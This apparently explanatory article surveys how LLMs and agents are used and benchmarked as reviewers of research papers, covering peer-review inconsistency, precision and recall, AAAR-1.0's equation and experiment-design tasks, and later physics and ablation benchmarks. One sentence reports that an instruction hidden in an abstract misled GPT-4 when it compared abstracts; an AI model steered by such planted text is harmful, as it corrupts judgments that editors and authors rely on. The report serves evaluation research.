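# LLM agents as reviewers of research papers: what the benchmarks test and where agent reviews fall short

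## What a paper review does and how its quality can be measured

In peer review, researchers judge a paper by others in their field before a journal or conference publishes it. Editors use the reviews to decide what to publish, and authors use them to improve the work. Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text in reply to instructions, have also written such reviews. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, supplied a machine-written review for each of 22,977 papers, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). It is hard to establish whether these reviews are good, and much of the difficulty comes from peer review itself.

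### From submission to decision

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Many studies of AI reviewing draw on two of them, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because both make reviews public.

NeurIPS has a fairly typical review process, which its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) set out with dates. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. An area chair, a senior researcher who looks after a batch of submissions, recommends reviewers, and usually at least three of them write a review, for which they have about five weeks. The authors then have a week to reply (the author response, or rebuttal). Reviewers and authors discuss the paper for a week, then reviewers and the area chair discuss it for another, and reviewers can revise their reviews as they go. Finally,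 the area chair writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviews and the authors' reply and recommends a decision, and settles on acceptance or rejection with a more senior colleague. In 2026 NeurIPS also piloted an early meta-review that authors see before they reply (*Refining the Review Cycle*, 2026).

Reviewing takes a great deal of labour. In slides on AI reviewing, Khuong, Guyon and colleagues report that the main track of NeurIPS 2025 had 21,575 submissions, 20,518 reviewers and an acceptance rate of 24.52%. ICLR 2027 is larger, with 40,458 papers that had received 125,048 reviews by early November 2026. Assuming three hours per review, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that these reviews took 188 working years.

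The review follows a form. It opens with a summary that the paper's authors should be able to agree with, then lists strengths and weaknesses in quality (whether the work is sound), clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also asks a few questions whose answers could change the verdict, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

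Some of these parts are much easier to check than others. Anyone can check a summary against the paper. A weakness like "the second proof fails when n is odd" is either right or wrong, though an expert may need a day to check it. The judgement "not original enough" depends on what the expert has read and how much novelty they want. Even a correct factual remark can be a fair criticism of only some papers. Under the current NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, for example, reviewers should not penalise a theory paper for having no experiments. A score can only be compared with other people's scores. Several of the more careful studies therefore set the score aside and split the review into individual criticisms, each about one aspect of the paper.

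### AI reviewers, agents and judges

An AI reviewer is a system that uses a language model to review papers. In the simplest version, called a single-prompt review, the model receives the paper and one instruction and writes the review in one response. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools. It can open the supplementary files, run the authors' code or search the literature before writing its review.

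Single-prompt reviewers and agents can differ widely in what they are given and what they can do with it. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the first 6,500 tokens (word pieces) of each paper and no figures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a folder with the main text, supplementary material, figures and source code. They describe one agent's criticism of a chemistry method whose code passes a matrix to a standard solver without any check. The agent's evidence included a small reproduction in which the solver crashed on a singular matrix. Few human reviewers would go that far, and NeurIPS does not require them to read the supplement. A good or bad result for single-prompt reviews is therefore weak evidence about agents.

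Language models are also used to evaluate reviews. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models or of people, for instance by deciding whether two criticisms make the same point. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of reviews, but its mistakes directly introduce errors into the results.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most scores in this field reduce to three numbers. Suppose a paper has eight faults and everyone agrees what they are. The list of those faults is the reference answer, the human-made answer against which testers score an output. A reviewer lists ten faults, of which six are on the reference list and four are mistakes.

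- Precision is the share of the reviewer's points that are right: 6 of 10, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the real faults that the reviewer found: 6 of 8, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.90 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67.

F1 uses the harmonic mean so that a reviewer who does well on only one of precision and recall gets a low score. A second reviewer who lists forty faults, including all eight real ones, has a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of the two is 0.60, not far below the first reviewer's 0.675, but F1 is 0.33.

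F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed faults, but users may not. An author checking a draft the week before a deadline might be willing to read thirty-two false alarms to find eight real faults, while an area chair with many papers to handle would not.

### Two committees, one paper

The example assumes an agreed list of eight faults, but real papers have no such list. A 2014 experiment at NeurIPS showed how much experts disagree. The conference chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and they returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that went through both reviews, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both.

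The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment at a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 49.5% in 2014. Random acceptance would have made this about 77%.

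The 23% and the 50.6% describe the same disagreements. The 23% looks much better because most papers are rejected, so two committees will agree on many rejections by chance alone. It also somewhat understates the disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreement. *The Review Lottery* (2026) leaves them out and gets 26.6%.

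To learn why the committees differed, the chairs surveyed the area chairs involved and got answers on 99 of the 203 papers. Respondents considered the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. These cases matter most for testing an AI reviewer, because there was a right answer and a panel of experts failed to find it.

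Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the scores. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. With leniency removed, shared quality and the remainder had almost the same variance (1.28 and 1.27), so roughly half of the variation in scores came from individual reviewers' opinions. The scores of accepted papers did not predict their citations seven years later, although rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more.

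Single criticisms vary even more than decisions do. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the 2021 reviews into separate claims and compared the two committees. Only 34.3% of a reviewer's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. They also estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a long series of reviewers would eventually raise. The estimate uses a method from ecology that infers how many species a survey missed from the number seen only once or twice. It depends on how well the software merged different wordings of the same issue, since each failed merge makes reviewers look more different than they are. But it would take many failed merges for the true figure to be close to 100%.

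Human reviewers are sometimes wrong, too. Liu and colleagues found that 18.2% of their checkable claims were clearly refuted by the paper under review. An LLM judged the claims against the final version of each paper, so some of the refuted ones may have been fair until the authors fixed the problem.

Suppose the reference list of eight faults in the earlier example came from three human reviewers, as it would in practice. Suppose also that two of the four "mistakes" made by the invented reviewer that reported ten faults are real faults that none of the three mentioned. The measured precision is still 0.60, but the true precision is 0.80. If one of the eight reference faults is itself a misreading, the measured recall is also wrong. Under this method, an AI reviewer gets the same score for finding a real fault that the humans missed as for making one up.

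A reviewer that agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another is not necessarily a good reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence warn that "consistency does not imply correctness", since two committees that ranked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. At ICLR, reviewers' scores move closer together after the rebuttal. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated those shifts for 2024 without adding any new information about the papers, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged on the list fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so "belonged" here means being in the top 32% by whatever quality reviewers see in common. Real rebuttals do carry information, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

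### What the first studies measured

The earliest tests of GPT-4 as a reviewer measured either whether it found checkable faults or how well it matched human opinion. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, mostly used tasks with a right answer. They wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with a deliberate error, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. This count is generous, because an error counted as found if GPT-4 caught it in any of nine attempts (three tries with each of three prompts). GPT-4 also sometimes objected to correct claims. The six papers whose errors it missed all lacked a full proof, so it would have needed outside knowledge to tell that the claim was false. In their pilot, asking a specific question, such as whether any claim was false, got more useful answers than asking for a review.

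In Liu and Shah's second task, GPT-4 checked authors' answers to a conference checklist and was right on 86.6% of 119 items. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same, because Liu and Shah used only items to which the authors had answered "yes", and 86.6% of those answers were correct. GPT-4 did dispute three quarters of the authors' wrong answers. If its every answer was a plain yes or no, it caught 12 of 16 wrong answers and raised 12 false alarms, which is a recall of 75% and a precision of 50%. In the third task, GPT-4 had to pick the better of two abstracts, one of which was constructed to be better, and it chose wrongly in 6 of 10 pairs. Bombastic wording in the weaker abstract misled it in one pair, and an instruction hidden in the text misled it in another.

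Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 from ICLR. GPT-4 wrote each review from a single prompt. It then extracted the criticisms from its own review and the human ones, paired those that made the same point, and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. The researchers kept pairs rated 7 or higher. Their measure, the hit rate, is the share of criticisms in one review that match a criticism in another. This is equivalent to precision, with a single human review as the reference answer. When they compared two human reviews, they cut the first reviewer's list of criticisms to the length of GPT-4's to keep the comparison fair.

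| Hit rate against one human reviewer | GPT-4 | Another human |
|---|---|---|
| Nature-family journals | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 35.25% |

To test whether GPT-4 wrote remarks vague enough to fit any paper, the researchers paired its reviews with human reviews of a different paper from the same field. The hit rate in the Nature-family set fell to 0.43%. Another concern is that GPT-4 wrote the reviews, extracted the comments and judged which ones matched. The researchers compared its matching with their own reading of 12,035 pairs of comments and got an F1 of 82.4%, which is decent but too low to read much into a gap of two percentage points.

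GPT-4 overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as a second human did. That is a modest achievement because two humans overlap so little, and a comment that repeats a human's mistake still counts fully towards the hit rate. The overlap also doesn't show that GPT-4 commented on novelty about a tenth as often as people did. In a survey of 308 researchers who tried the system on their own papers, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, though people who volunteer for such a trial are probably inclined to like it.

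### AAAR-1.0 and the other kinds of test

By 2025 researchers had begun to build benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with reference answers on which anyone can score a new model. *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers four research tasks: judging whether an equation in a paper is right (1,049 correct equations, each with three false ones), planning a paper's experiments (100 papers), finding a paper's weaknesses (993 papers), and spotting unreliable sentences in human reviews (11,376 review segments). The fourth task reuses a dataset that some of the same researchers had released in 2024. Yes-or-no answers are scored with F1, and free-text answers with an LLM judge or a measure of text similarity. Nearly all the systems tested were plain language models, and only one was an agent framework.

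Other tests deal with the lack of a reference answer in different ways. Some researchers plant errors in real papers and count how many an AI reviewer catches. They know which errors to look for, but those errors are artificial. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms, some written by people and some by AI, for correctness, significance and evidence. Other researchers have authors, experts or an LLM judge compare two whole reviews of the same paper and choose the better one. A method that takes less work is to compare an AI reviewer's scores or accept-or-reject advice with the conference's decisions. Verma found that four of six OpenAI models accepted almost all of 137 papers from a conference that accepted fewer than a quarter. Some conferences also run trials on live submissions. NeurIPS (2026) randomly assigns its volunteer reviewers, paper by paper, to work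 alone, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance.

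## Testing whether a model can tell a right equation from a wrong one

Equations seem like a good first test of a reviewer because, unlike novelty or significance, they are supposed to be either right or wrong. In EquationInference, the first of AAAR-1.0's four tasks, a model reads a passage from a published paper with one equation removed. It then judges whether a candidate equation for the gap is "Correct" or "Wrong". The best model scored only eight points more than a program that always answers "Correct", but that score is little help in understanding how the models went wrong.

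### Where the equations came from

Lou and colleagues took the right equations from papers that language-processing conferences accepted between 2019 and 2023. They downloaded the LaTeX source (the code used to typeset a paper) of 1,762 papers, because software that extracts equations from PDFs often garbles them. A script chose up to three equations at random from each paper, 3,877 in all.

GPT-4 wrote the wrong equations. The researchers gave it the text before and after each missing equation, asked for the equation's source code, and repeated the request until they had three different answers. The wrong equations are therefore mostly GPT-4's failed guesses at the right one. Authors make other kinds of mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign or stating a bound without one of its conditions.

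Some variants contain symbols that the paper never defines, which makes them easy to spot as wrong. To remove these, Lou and colleagues had GPT-4 label each variant as correct or obviously flawed. But they showed it only the equation, without the surrounding text, so it could not check which symbols the paper defined. They also dropped an item only if GPT-4 labeled all three variants as flawed, so an item could keep one or two flawed variants. This step cut the 3,877 items to 1,449. Five senior PhD students then checked that all four equations in an item were well formed and that only one was correct once typeset. At least two students checked each item, and a single objection was enough to remove it. That left 1,049 right equations and 3,147 wrong ones.

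### What a score of 47.98% means

A program that calls every equation right finds all 1,049 right ones, so its recall is 100%. Its precision is 25%, because only 1,049 of the 4,196 equations are right. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ 1.25, or 40%. Lou and colleagues label this 40% a "random baseline" in the slides for their conference talk, *AAAR*, but a program that tossed a coin for each equation would have a recall of only 50% and an F1 of 33%.

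The published results date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1, at 47.98%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (46.74%) and OpenAI's o1 (46.35%). Among the open-weight models, Mixtral scored 40.90%, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 scored between 31% and 34%, about the same as a coin flip.

F1 alone does not show how many wrong equations a model accepted, but precision and recall do. o3-mini had a precision of 34.34% and a recall of 79.59%. Its recall means that it accepted about 835 of the 1,049 right equations. Its precision means that those 835 were 34.34% of all the equations it accepted, so it accepted about 2,431 in total, of which about 1,596 were wrong.

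| | Accepted by o3-mini | Rejected by o3-mini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right equations | 835 | 214 | 1,049 |
| Wrong equations | 1,596 | 1,551 | 3,147 |

So o3-mini passed 51% of the wrong equations. The same calculation for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 77%.

The model o3-mini accepted 80% of the right equations and 51% of the wrong ones. A model that ignored the content would accept both at the same rate, so o3-mini could tell them apart to some degree, though far too poorly for anyone to rely on it. On their project page, Lou and colleagues interpret high recall with low precision as a sign that the models call any equation correct without reasoning about the paper, which seems too strong a conclusion for o3-mini.

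The scores also depend on the choice to count "right" as the answer to be found, whereas a reviewer's job is to find the wrong equations. If "wrong" is the answer to be found, o3-mini has a precision of 88% (1,551 of its 1,765 rejections), a recall of 49% and an F1 of 63%. This F1 is higher than under the original scoring, but lower than the 86% that a program would get by rejecting every equation.

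The 88% would also be lower in a real paper, because it depends on three quarters of the test equations being wrong. Suppose a paper has 40 equations, two of them wrong, and o3-mini makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test. It would catch one of the two wrong equations and reject about eight of the 38 right ones, so only one in nine of its objections would be valid. Anyone who tests a reviewer on equations should therefore report both the share of wrong equations caught and the share of right ones rejected, since neither rate depends on how many of the test equations are wrong.

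### Choosing among four is a different test

In the first version of the benchmark, from 2024, the model saw four equations at once and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 61.10%, ahead of o1-preview (59.49%), GPT-4 (49.85%) and GPT-4o (43.18%). Two open models scored below 5% because they often copied LaTeX from the passage instead of choosing an option.

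Claude 3.5 Sonnet was thus the best model at picking the right equation out of four, yet it accepted three quarters of the wrong ones when it saw them one at a time. Both results are possible because a model choosing among four options knows that exactly one is right and only has to decide which looks best. When it sees a single equation, it has to decide how much doubt is enough to object. GPT-4 also wrote three of the four options and a person wrote the other, so a model may be able to identify the right one without checking the mathematics. The single-equation test is closer to a human reviewer's job, since a reviewer never gets three alternatives to compare with the printed equation.

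The two versions are easy to confuse because they use the same 1,049 items. The public dataset, *AAAR-1.0 Benchmark*, stores each item as the text before the gap, the text after it, four options and the answer, so a tester can run either version. A score is of little use unless it is reported with the version used.

### Are the wrong equations wrong?

The students had to confirm that only one equation in each item was correct after typesetting. The slides describe a narrower check, that every variant differs from the original once typeset. But two equations can look different and mean the same thing. Also, many equations in language-processing papers are definitions, and a different definition is not false in the way a faulty derivation is.

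One sample item in Lou and colleagues' paper defines an emotion score for a social group. The original equation and GPT-4's variant both sum over a set of words linked to the group and divide by the size of the set. The variant may be little more than another way of writing the same average, but the answer key marks it as wrong, so a model that accepted it might still have understood the method.

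Nobody has published a count of such cases, but they would have to be very common to change the overall result. If a tenth of the 3,147 wrong variants were actually acceptable, and o3-mini had accepted those as often as it accepted right equations, it would still have accepted about 47% of the truly wrong ones.

Publication does not guarantee that an equation is correct, so some of the "right" equations may be wrong. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 published machine learning papers. It reported an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). If that rate holds for the whole sample, the papers average about two real mathematical errors each, many of them typos. A randomly chosen equation is still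 very likely to be right, so these errors probably have very little effect on the EquationInference scores.

The wrong variants also all come from GPT-4. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that language models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own, which would make these variants especially hard for GPT-4 and its close relatives to reject. The multiple-choice results show no obvious sign of this, as GPT-4 did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Still, the test measures how well models detect GPT-4's errors in particular. A tester could at least draw the variants from several models and include real mistakes that authors have corrected.

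*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) tests models without showing them incorrect versions of equations. A model reads part of a recent paper and forecasts how a displayed equation continues. Its score depends on how well the forecast helps to predict the actual continuation. Using recent papers makes it less likely that the model has seen the answer. But the score measures agreement with the paper, so it can't show whether the paper's equation is correct.

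### What the models got to see

Lou and colleagues cut the context to 1,000 words on each side of the gap. The papers averaged 4,377 words before the equation and 6,362 after it, so the models received less than a fifth of the text. If a paper defines a symbol in its second section and uses it in an appendix, the definition can easily fall outside the window.

The researchers also tested other context lengths, from 100 to 1,500 words on each side of the gap. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o improved up to about 1,000 words and then levelled off, while the open models stopped benefiting at 300. This suggests that the most useful information is usually close to the gap. We can't infer from this how a model would perform with the whole paper, since even 1,500 words is about a third of the average text before the gap. The models also didn't have the authors' code, which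 an agent could compare with an equation.

The models also had to answer with a single word. Some, such as o1 and o3-mini, reason internally before they answer, but the others had to judge each equation without writing down any steps. The instructions did not mention that three quarters of the candidates were wrong, so a model that reasonably assumed that equations in published papers are usually right would have accepted too many wrong ones.

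Memorisation could inflate scores. The source papers were public for years before most of these models finished training, and a model that has memorised a paper can recognise its equation without understanding it. Lou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating such models' scores as an upper bound. The problem matters little for the 2024 models, since whatever they remembered did not help them much, but it would matter a great deal for a model that scored 95% today.

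### Later models

There appear to be no published EquationInference results for models newer than o3-mini. The 47.98% therefore reflects what models could do in early 2025, and evidence about current models has to come from other tests. The old results are also hard to examine, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *AAAR-1.0 (EqInfer)*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, has item-by-item answers for only one model, Gemini Pro, and only for the multiple-choice version.

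Bianchi and colleagues' checker comes closest to doing a reviewer's work, because it receives a whole paper with no hint of where an error might be. One run of GPT-5 lists possible mistakes, and a second run removes any that turn out not to be mistakes. For example, it found a gap in the proof of a theorem in a 2021 paper on neural networks for graphs. The proof relies on the claim that if two graphs have the same final representation, they must have the same set of end nodes. But the final step pools the nodes' values into one collection, so equal results show only that the pooled values are equal. No single equation was wrong, so a test that shows one equation at a time would have missed the problem.

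The 83.2% figure relies on the researchers' own judgment of the checker's objections, and they drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already reported at least one potentially serious mistake. The figure also doesn't account for errors the checker missed. When the researchers planted errors, the checker caught 60% of them. Still, about five in six of its objections were valid, a far higher share than the one in nine that o3-mini's error rates imply.

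Tests on proofs show large differences between recent models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.93 at the hardest of three levels, GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.71. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, recognised only 27 of 103 correct proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 91. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem in EquationInference, where it accepted too many incorrect equations. Models from one company can therefore err in opposite directions, so a tester has to measure both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances for each new model.

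### Solving a problem and checking an equation

Models have improved much more at technical calculation. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models including o1 and o3-mini failed to solve most of its research-level problems. By October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had reported a nearly perfect score on a different set of research problems.

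The researchers collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. Most adapt a known technique to a new case, so they are real research calculations but not major open problems. The agents worked alone and could write and run code. To avoid needing an LLM judge, the researchers rewrote each problem to have a numerical answer that is hard to guess.

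| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

GPT-6 Astra's runs with web search cost $116 in total, or less than $3 per problem. Each agent attempted the set only once, so differences of a few problems mean little. Web search barely changed the scores, although many problems depend on formulas from earlier papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. If the same is true of language-processing papers, a current model could do well on EquationInference by recalling the original papers.

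At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When the researchers went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's. This is evidence that a reviewing agent can expose an error a specialist has overlooked by working out the result independently, even if it isn't looking for errors.

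The method works when an equation follows from premises that the paper states clearly, but many equations don't. For example, authors choose a loss function (the quantity that a model's training tries to reduce) rather than derive it, so the reviewer has to check whether it matches the description in the text, the code and the way later sections use it.

The problems in *TheoPhysEval* also come with the question already framed, whereas a reviewer has to decide which of a paper's many equations is worth a day of checking, then reconstruct the assumptions behind it. Some of the weaker agents' failures show how easy it is to get those assumptions wrong. In a problem about a four-dimensional model of a black hole, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a published paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them. The formulas are correct in that paper, so a reviewer who checked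 them against it would find no error.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that numerical agreement does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. Two mistakes can cancel, or a proof can reach a true statement through a false step. Disagreement does not establish an error either, because the two answers may use different conventions. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their final runs that two of their problems did not fully specify the conventions, and they had to accept more than one answer. In a review, an agent could easily report such a difference as an error.

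*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers weak evidence that a model able to solve a problem can also check someone else's solution. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and their judgments were correct more often than the steps were. But a model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were correct, so this shows only that the models did better than approving everything, the same low bar as the 40% in EquationInference.

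## Testing whether a model can plan the experiments a paper needs

ExperimentDesign, the second task in AAAR-1.0, tests whether a model can identify what evidence an idea needs. The model reads a paper up to its first experiment and lists the experiments the authors should run. In a separate step, it explains why each experiment belongs in the paper. Unlike an equation, a plan of experiments isn't simply right or wrong, because two good research groups would test the same idea in different ways. A reviewer still has to judge whether the experiments in a paper are enough.

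### How experts made the reference lists

Lou and colleagues started from more than 10,000 AI papers from 2018 to 2023 that had appeared at well-known conferences. Ten senior PhD students, who each had a publication at a leading venue and regular reviewing experience, bid for papers that interested them and took ten each. They read each paper in full, marked its key experiments and wrote down what each one did and why the authors ran it. They skipped minor experiments, such as extra analyses in an appendix.

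A different expert then checked whether the list was complete and the reasons plausible. The annotator had to accept or rebut each comment, and the two discussed the list until they agreed. The resulting lists contain 5.7 experiments on average, ranging from 2 to 13. This check catches oversights, but it doesn't measure how much the two experts' lists would have differed if each had worked alone.

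Papers often mention their experiments early on, so GPT-4 deleted the sentences that revealed them, about 9.8% of the text's sentences. The model is then prompted to imagine being the authors and to "recover the deleted experiments". The task and its scoring are based on recovering the original experiments, which is slightly different from proposing the best possible plan.

### Comparing two lists of experiments

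An LLM judge, GPT-4o, compares the model's list of experiments, p₁ to pₘ, with the experts' reference list, g₁ to gₙ. For each experiment in either list, the judge's answer f is 1 if the other list as a whole covers that experiment, and 0 if it doesn't.

- En-Precision = (1/m) × Σ f(pᵢ, g), the share of the model's experiments that the reference list covers.
- En-Recall = (1/n) × Σ f(gⱼ, p), the share of the reference experiments that the model's list covers.

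"En" stands for entailment, meaning that one text follows from another. Suppose a model proposes eight experiments for a paper with six reference experiments. If the judge finds two of the eight in the reference list and two of the six in the model's list, En-Precision is 2/8, or 25%, and En-Recall is 2/6, or 33%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 29%.

The two counts can differ because the judge compares each experiment with a whole list. A vague proposal like "compare the method with existing ones on several datasets" could match three reference experiments at once, so vague proposals can raise recall.

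To explain why each experiment is needed, the model receives the experts' experiments instead of its own, so that a poor plan doesn't also lead to poor explanations. The score is S-Match = (1/m) × Σ sim(pᵢ, gᵢ), where pᵢ is now the model's reason for experiment i and gᵢ is the experts' reason. SentenceBERT computes sim by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the two lists are. Simply repeating each experiment's description as its reason already scores 40.32.

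### Results from 2024 and early 2025

No model got an F1 much above 30%. The last column of the table gives the share of reasons that people found acceptable in a smaller check on 20 papers, where they couldn't see the models' names. All values are percentages except S-Match.

| Model | En-Precision | En-Recall | F1 | S-Match | Reasons accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 28.70 | 37.67 | 30.17 | 54.01 | not tested |
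| o1-preview | 28.13 | 38.59 | 30.13 | 58.55 | 76.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.48 | 42.09 | 27.99 | 53.03 | 61.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.66 | 34.92 | 27.25 | 52.87 | 55.07 |
| GPT-4o | 22.25 | 36.59 | 25.03 | 54.79 | 69.72 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.10 | 29.76 | 22.92 | 50.05 | 22.93 |

S-Match ranks the five models that people checked in the same order as the people did, which Lou and colleagues take as support for the measure. But Llama 3.1 and o1-preview are only 8.5 points apart on S-Match and 53 points apart in accepted reasons. A tester could therefore use S-Match to order models, but not to estimate how many of a model's reasons an expert would accept.

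These scores probably understate what the models could do with the full text. The input averaged 4,288 words, but the main test cut it to 2,000 words for open-weight models and 3,000 for the others. When Lou and colleagues varied the length, the experiment lists kept improving up to about 8,000 tokens. The explanations hardly changed, which suggests that the models worked out the reasons from the experiments alone. This is often possible because anyone in the field can explain why a paper compares its method with older ones. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the paper.

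Claude 3.5 Sonnet's S-Match rose from 53.03 to 59.11 when the model could see the whole list of experiments, and the other closed models also improved.

Adding the paper's figures to the input barely changed GPT-4o's F1, which went from 25.03% to 25.39%, and lowered the F1 of InternVL2, an open model, from 24.26% to 15.04%. InternVL2 received only two figures per paper, picked at random, so its result is weak evidence of whether the right diagram would help.

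### Good experiments that the authors did not run

The reference list records only what one group of authors did, so a good proposal that isn't on it counts as a mistake, just as a valid criticism does when it is missing from a list of faults taken from human reviews. Low precision can therefore mean that the models propose useless experiments or that the reference lists omit useful ones.

Lou and colleagues had senior PhD students rate the proposed experiments for 15 papers that matched nothing in the reference. Two students rated each proposal as "necessary", "optional" or "unrelated", and a third settled disagreements. An experiment was necessary if reviewers would very probably reject the paper without it. Optional experiments were useful extras, such as testing whether a mathematics model is sensitive to the wording of questions. Unrelated experiments were ones the authors could leave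 out without any loss. A bare request for "an ablation study" could also count as unrelated. A reviewing prompt reproduced in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) treats requests for more baselines as similarly generic.

| Model | Unmatched proposals | Rated necessary | En-Precision | En-Precision if necessary proposals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 71 | 35.84% | 28.13% | about 54% |
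| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59 | 30.59% | 28.66% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 21.78% | 24.48% | about 41% |

The last column is a rough calculation, because it applies ratings from 15 papers to precision measured on 100. But the correction nearly doubles o1-preview's precision, and it would be larger if optional experiments counted. It also separates models with similar automatic scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview each proposed about 25 necessary new experiments, but a reader had to sort through 41 more proposals to find Claude's.

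The ratings are also open to doubt. All of these papers got into well-known conferences, apparently without experiments that the raters thought reviewers would insist on. The raters may have been more generous than their instructions allowed, and some of the experiments may have been in an appendix that the annotators skipped.

In at least one case, the judge seems to have missed a match. For WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia, a model proposed testing performance without fine-tuning (further training on the dataset). The raters called this new and necessary, but the reference list of experiments already includes a very similar one, which tests existing models on the dataset without fine-tuning. The missed match lowered the model's precision.

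The raters could also see the reference list and knew that the proposals came from models. Either fact could have influenced their ratings.

### Scoring a plan before seeing the reference

In *AbGen*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by controlling when the experts see the reference. Their benchmark covers ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. It has 1,500 examples from 807 language-processing papers. A model receives a summary of a paper's background, method and main results, and the name of one component, then designs an ablation for that component.

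Experts then score the design from 1 to 5 for importance, faithfulness (whether it fits the paper's set-up) and soundness (whether someone could carry it out from the description). They see what the authors did only after submitting their scores, and may then correct anything they overlooked. A good design that differs from the original can get full marks. Four experts scored 40 outputs separately, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was between 0.71 and 0.78.

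| Source of the design | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| Original paper | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| o4-mini | 4.23 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.26 | 3.43 | 4.00 | 3.90 |

Two experts who had not written the papers produced designs as good as the published ones, at least on the 20 examples they tried. The models fell short even under a scoring method that allowed for originality, so the incomplete reference can't fully explain their low scores. Their largest gap was in faithfulness. Qwen3-235B scored highest of all the models for importance, but its designs often conflicted with the experiments already in the paper. An agent reviewer with this weakness could request an experiment that makes sense in general but not for the paper at hand.

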